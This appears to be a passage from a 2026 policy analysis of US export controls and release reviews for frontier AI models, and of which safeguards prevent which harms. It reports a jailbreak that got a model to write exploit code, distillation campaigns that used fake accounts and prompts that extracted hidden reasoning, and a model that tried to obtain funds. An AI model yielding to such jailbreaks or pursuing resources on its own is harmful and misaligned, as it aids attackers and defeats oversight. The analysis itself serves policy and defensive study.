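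The order's 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes them as a period before public release. The order sets no date for public release and does not require anyone's approval for it. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. King & Spalding quotes a social media post in which the White House said it was not overseeing AI models because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

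Two standard clauses at the end of the order leave agencies' existing legal powers intact and give developers no rights enforceable in court. An agency with the power to restrict a model could therefore still use that power, even against a company that had cooperated, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

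At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

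Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain why that risk was unacceptable three days after the launch. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

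*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

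Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Still, these findings mostly concern one technique. An official could reasonably worry that if Amazon had found a minor bypass so quickly, someone else would find a worse one. Anthropic itself expects people will eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

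On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day.

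By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards before broad release, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

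Most of those promises cover much more than fixing Amazon's jailbreak. They are voluntary, but the Commerce Department can send another letter if it is dissatisfied. This gives it much more leverage than anyone outside Anthropic has over the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What an export control can reach

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US controls on exports of civilian technology, under a 2018 statute. It normally writes a rule to restrict a technology generally, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), extending the controls to AI models and to providing access to them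 was unprecedented.

Export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This is how Lutnick could restrict what Anthropic's own researchers used at work.

The law professor Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, but how well it applies depends on what the government is trying to control.

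| What the government controls | How well export law fits | Effect on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Best, because the weights are the technology itself | Little for ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it can bar foreign staff from working on them |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use cyberattack tools | Depends on whether the developer's filters block such answers |
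| Any use of the running model | Worst, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software hosted in the US | Cuts off every foreign user and, if the developer can't check nationality, everyone else |

Anthropic understood the order to cover any use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access. A further difficulty, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. In May 2025, the Trump administration had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

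Four House members, two from each party, raised some of these problems in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had relied on a regulation about military intelligence uses, and whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted, and whether the department had applied the same standard to other developers' models.

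Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said it didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement.

A developer has few quick ways to contest such a letter. The 2018 statute exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. But in the Pentagon dispute, even an emergency court order in Anthropic's favor took weeks. Negotiating with the officials who had issued the letter was more practical, and the company got Fable 5 back in 18 days.

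Export controls can do much less about open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that they work only at certain chokepoints once a developer has published a model. The government can therefore act most effectively against an American company that hosts its own models.

### OpenAI's request from the White House

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26 but instead gave access to around 20 companies that day. Altman told employees that the government was approving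 access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a wider launch on July 7. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. The request delayed the public release by 13 days.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI apparently faced no formal order, so it could probably have launched on schedule without breaking the law. But it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models. It also made clear that it disliked the arrangement, saying such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

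The request also went further than the executive order, which describes early access for the government and its chosen partners but not a delay in public release. The agencies had not finished the framework, so OpenAI had no completed procedure to follow and officials had no deadline for deciding.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and made the case at length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, the system came from several steps combined. The government set up a review, forced one company to withdraw its models, and then decided who could use a second company's model and when the public could have it. After that, Conner argues, no developer could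 treat the review as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime.

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary, that the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement, and that the letter to Anthropic was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. After reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. But when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. That largely concedes Conner's point, because a company has little freedom to decline a review if the reviewer can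 then shut down its product.

The events of June support the argument well. Lutnick's letter required a license, although only for foreign access, and OpenAI waited for permission it had no known legal duty to obtain. The events are weaker evidence of a permanent system, because both cases happened before the framework existed and neither involved a company that had refused to let the government test its model. Anthropic had cooperated with testing before the launch. If Sacks is right, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to fix a specific flaw, which is closer to a product recall than to licensing.

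The arrangement gives developers less certainty than a formal license, which normally comes with published standards and some assurance that the holder may go ahead. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable 5 but lost the model three days after launch. In its June 12 statement, the company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

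The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. Only participating companies may see the details, and AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it. When Conner wrote in October, the framework was still secret, and it was unclear whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

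Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help people cheat on it. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Without such a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a later model, such as GPT-6 Astra, needed the government's permission or only went through its tests.

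### Looser limits on use, tighter limits on release

In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits on how the military could use Claude. In June, the Commerce Department imposed a release limit that Anthropic considered unnecessary. In both cases, officials refused to let a company have the final say on a matter of national security, so the two demands are less contradictory than they look.

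Retaliation is another possible explanation. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks after the letter, the White House asked OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to limit its own model. This suggests that at least some officials were worried about hacking, whatever Hegseth's motives were.

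The government had much more control over release than over usage limits. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's signature to change the limits on Claude's use but never got it. The Commerce Department could act without the agreement of Anthropic or its customers, and Anthropic shut off both models within hours.

Either a developer or the government can stop a release, so government pressure to withhold a model, as in June, can't make a company break its own promise to withhold one. But the government could also press for a release. If Anthropic withheld a model that the military wanted, the government could again threaten to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, and a voluntary safety framework would give the company little legal protection.

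The June letter also left most decisions before release to Anthropic. It barred foreign employees from using the two models, whatever their work, but as reported it did not stop American employees from using them or training their successors.

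## Which measure can prevent which harm

A measure can prevent a harm only if it binds the person or system that would cause that harm and takes effect in time. The table below applies this test to six harms.

| Harm | What can prevent it | When it acts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help through a hosted model | Filters, monitoring and vetted access | At each request | Successful jailbreaks, and requests to other models |
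| Lawful but dangerous use by a government | A contract term, or a refusal to supply | Before delivery | Violations that nobody reports, and purchases from other suppliers |
| Theft of weights | Security, or a decision not to train the model | Before training | Attackers too strong for the security |
| A misaligned model inside the company | Alignment tests, limited access and monitoring | Before and during internal use | Faults that the tests and monitors miss |
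| Misuse of an open-weight model | Leaving dangerous material out of training, or not publishing | Before release | Abilities that remain, or that users train back in |
| Copying through a model's outputs | Account checks, detection and limited access | At sign-up and at each request | Copying spread thinly over many accounts |

### Weapons help through a hosted model

Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's systems, where a filter can block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. A usage policy alone won't deter a person planning a mass killing, but it gives the developer grounds to close the account. A release commitment helps earlier, by requiring the developer to have a working filter before any customer can use the model.

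Anthropic recommends that developers either restrict what their models will do or quickly detect and act on usage policy violations, and that they make a strong case that people can't reliably get around these measures. The measures also have to cover everyone with access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its filters had not covered some contractors.

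Filters work best when a dangerous request looks different from ordinary ones, so they are less suited to stopping cyberattacks. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic argues that the greater risk lies across the whole "cyber kill chain", the steps from scouting a target to stealing its data, and not just in writing code that exploits a flaw. Many of those steps resemble normal office or engineering work, so a filter that looks for exploit code may miss most of the help an attacker gets.

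Blocked users can also go elsewhere. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of all attempted misuse passes through one developer, which stops 90% of it:

0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The developer blocks 54% of all attempts. If half of the people it blocks then succeed with another model, the net reduction is much smaller:

0.54 × 0.50 = 0.27

A filter that works 90% of the time prevents only 27% of the misuse. Improving it to 99% would raise the net reduction to just under 30%. If only a quarter of the blocked users succeeded elsewhere, the 90% filter would reduce misuse by about 40%. This developer might therefore prevent more misuse by persuading a competitor to adopt the same filter than by improving its own.

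The share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere depends on the harm. It may be close to zero for a novel biological weapon if only one or two models could help, and very high for a phishing email. The calculation also assumes that all attempts are equally dangerous, but the 10% that get past the filter probably come from the more skillful attackers.

### Lawful but dangerous use by a government

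Commitments that apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold mostly do not prevent mass surveillance, because a model far below any threshold for catastrophic risk may still be good enough for it. Of the developer's own measures, only a contract term or a refusal to supply the customer applies directly to this harm.

A training choice wouldn't help much either. A model uses the same skills to find a terrorist's contacts in phone records as it does to find a protester's, so a developer can't remove one ability without removing the other.

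A contract term can work if the government has no good alternative, but after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other suppliers accepted broader ones. In the example above, that would put the share who succeed elsewhere near 100% and the net reduction near zero, apart from any delay or difference in model quality. Legislation has a much better chance of preventing this harm. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy location records, the rule would apply whichever model they used.

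Anthropic expects that its capability-gated commitment on misaligned models may eventually apply to models that governments use in high-stakes settings. That would address the danger that the model itself sabotages the work, but it would not stop an agency from using a reliable model for mass surveillance.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights can be stolen from the early stages of training, long before the developer has customers. If the developer decides not to release the model, the weights are still on its servers, and a thief may want them more because nobody else can offer anything as good. A commitment to have adequate security before training can therefore help prevent theft, while a commitment that applies only to release may come too late.

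The security a developer needs depends on who might attack it. For models that could help with known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. It recommends much stronger security for models that reach its most dangerous thresholds. It would base that higher standard on the strongest plausible attackers not covered by a credible safety regime, so an international agreement that included China's leading developers could reduce the security each company needs.

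Unauthorized access to a model is less serious than theft of its weights. A developer that finds unauthorized users can cut them off and change how it checks accounts, but neither step stops someone who has copied the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, according to the magazine Security Management.

### A misaligned model inside the company

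Neither an acceptable-use policy nor a commitment limited to public release covers a model that its developer uses internally. The developer has to test the model before giving it important work, limit what it can access, and monitor what it does.

Whether monitoring can prevent a harm depends partly on when the monitoring happens. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Offline monitoring examines work the model has already done, so it can reveal a pattern of bad behavior but can't prevent the first instance. A check on a pull request can stop a harmful change before anyone else builds on it.

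Limits on a model's access protect the company even if its monitors fail. A model that can read code but can't alter training data or copy weights has fewer ways to do lasting damage. Outsiders know little about these limits. The Office of Rep. Casar complained, in a follow-up letter about three security incidents that Anthropic found in its test runs, that the company had not fully explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The congressman also asked how one of Anthropic's models had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

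Employees need restrictions too, because internal tools often have fewer safeguards than public products. For companies that reach its automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy, backed by controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. These measures would stop a malicious insider from using a well-behaved model to cause a catastrophe, but not a model with dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic warns that such a model might also manipulate the evidence people use to assess it.

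### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

With open weights, a developer's last chance to prevent misuse comes before publication. The Chinese company Moonshot has tried two approaches.

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American government testing institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading US models, but that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial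 access.

Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights under a license that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive, but a criminal could ignore it.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed the model itself by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws.

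| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over K3. The released K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3. Much of this skill probably comes from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

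But Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the cuts achieved that. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points on this test. An attacker who picks the model with the highest score now has no reason to choose K3.1 Pro. The cuts therefore limited its marginal risk much better than its absolute ability.

The main advantage of leaving material out of training is that every copy of K3.1 Pro lacks it, whoever runs the model. A group with its own collection of exploit code could train some of the ability back in, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so this would take far more hardware than most individual criminals have. The omission also affects legitimate users, because people who defend software need to understand how attackers break it.

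### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Google offers distillation tools to its cloud customers but forbids anyone to distill its Gemini models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

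Distillation can copy selected abilities of a leading model at a much lower cost, though it can't reproduce everything the model can do. This matters for safety because the copy doesn't come with the original developer's filters or account checks. If the copy's maker publishes its weights, anyone can use the copied abilities.

In an advisory published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of breaking these terms on a large scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fraudulent accounts, requests routed through resellers that removed identifying information, and systems that automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one. They also described prompts that tricked models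 into revealing hidden reasoning. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, adds that teams of developers allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. The spokesperson also called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had similarly denied in July that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while defending distillation as widespread practice, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes in the introduction to its translation.

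The ministry has a point about the technique, since distillation is not in itself illegal and American courts might not enforce a contract term against it. But the agencies objected mainly to companies distilling models without permission and disguising their identities. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that in private talks that July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

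The evidence of distillation is also uneven. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when US officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, outside researchers said the evidence was lacking. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Reuters found more independent evidence of distillation in Chinese research papers. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to help train an Alibaba model. This proves such training happens, but not that companies did it with millions of answers from fraudulent accounts.

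For the larger campaigns, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

| When Anthropic reported it | Whom it accused | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, April to June |
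| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 150 million exchanges, May to July |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the June figures from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and the September figure from a Chinese-language report, Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time. Either the copying grew very quickly that summer, or Anthropic later found a lot of copying that it had missed in June.

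If these figures are roughly right, the terms did little to deter copying. They gave Anthropic a reason to close accounts, but it first had to find them. The June figures average 1,160 exchanges per account over two or three months, no more than a busy programmer might send. Moonshot's alleged method would have been even harder to spot, because the requests were real users' questions. According to Now財經, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude in ten days and used the answers for training.

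The agencies suggested that developers secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected copiers. This could spoil the copied data even if the developer never identified the culprit. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. That would itself be a serious safety problem if the customer was checking a drug dose or repairing critical software. Better identity checks and shared intelligence about suspicious accounts seem safer, although they raise costs and give honest users somewhat less privacy.

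A release commitment can prevent copying more reliably than usage restrictions, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't reach. Limited release reduces the number of accounts to check, but copying could still happen through any approved customer. Even ending copying completely might not preserve a lead. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also matter.

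### What a delay buys

Competitors also limit what a developer can achieve by delaying a release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company delays a dangerous model by six weeks and a rival releases an equally capable one after four. The delay alone keeps a model of that kind from anyone outside the companies for four weeks, after which an attacker can use the rival's.

The safeguards that the company builds during the delay may prevent more harm in the long run than the delay itself. Suppose people would make 100 serious attempts at misuse each week once such a model was available. The delay prevents up to 400 attempts. If the safeguards then achieve the 27% net reduction from the earlier example, they prevent 27 attempts a week, and after about 15 weeks they have prevented more than the delay did.

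Both halves of this calculation could overstate the benefit of the delay. Some attackers will wait out the four weeks, so the delay only postpones their attempts, although defenders can use the time to repair vulnerable software. A company that hosts its model could also release it first and add the same safeguards six weeks later, so the later benefit comes from the delay only if the company would otherwise have built them late, badly or not at all. This doesn't apply to open weights, because the company can't add the safeguards after release.

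A real lead may last longer than four weeks. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivaled Mythos at hacking. Even that lead lasted less than six months, so a developer that relies on delay has to use the time well.

### How the measures depend on each other

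Many companies meet a release commitment by adding deployment controls, so the commitment is only as effective as those controls. Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 depends on better misuse classifiers. Those classifiers depend on a decision about what to prohibit, and on account checks that let approved researchers do work the classifiers would otherwise block.

The controls also depend on the commitment. If a company that is losing customers decides to loosen its filter after specifically promising to keep it, the decision is more visible and employees can cite the promise when they object.

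If a hosted model's weights are stolen, only the choices made in training still offer any protection, so every other safeguard depends on weight security. Copying has a similar but weaker effect, because another developer gains some of the model's abilities and decides which safeguards to add.

A filter, a usage policy and an account ban all fail together if someone steals the model's weights, so counting them as three separate layers of protection can be misleading. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more independent layer because it still works after a theft, even if it reduces the danger only a little.

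### A checklist for choosing or judging a measure

1. Name the harm and who or what would cause it. A usage policy binds customers, so it can't stop a thief or a misaligned model.
2. Find the last moment at which anyone could still prevent the harm, and rule out measures that act later. For stolen weights, security has to be ready before training starts. For open weights, safeguards have to be ready before publication.
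3. Find out who runs the model at that moment. A developer can't filter requests on a customer's closed network, whatever its contract prohibits.
4. Work out where a blocked user would go next and how soon. If an equally good model is available without the restriction, look for a rule that covers every developer, or for a way to use the time gained.
5. Check who can waive the measure, and whether an outsider would notice if the developer broke its promise.
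6. Estimate the cost to legitimate users, such as the biologist whose questions the filter refuses or the security team that needs to test an exploit.
7. Plan for the measure to fail. A developer can tighten a hosted model's filter the next day, but it can't take back published or stolen weights, so it should require much stronger evidence of safety before it risks either.
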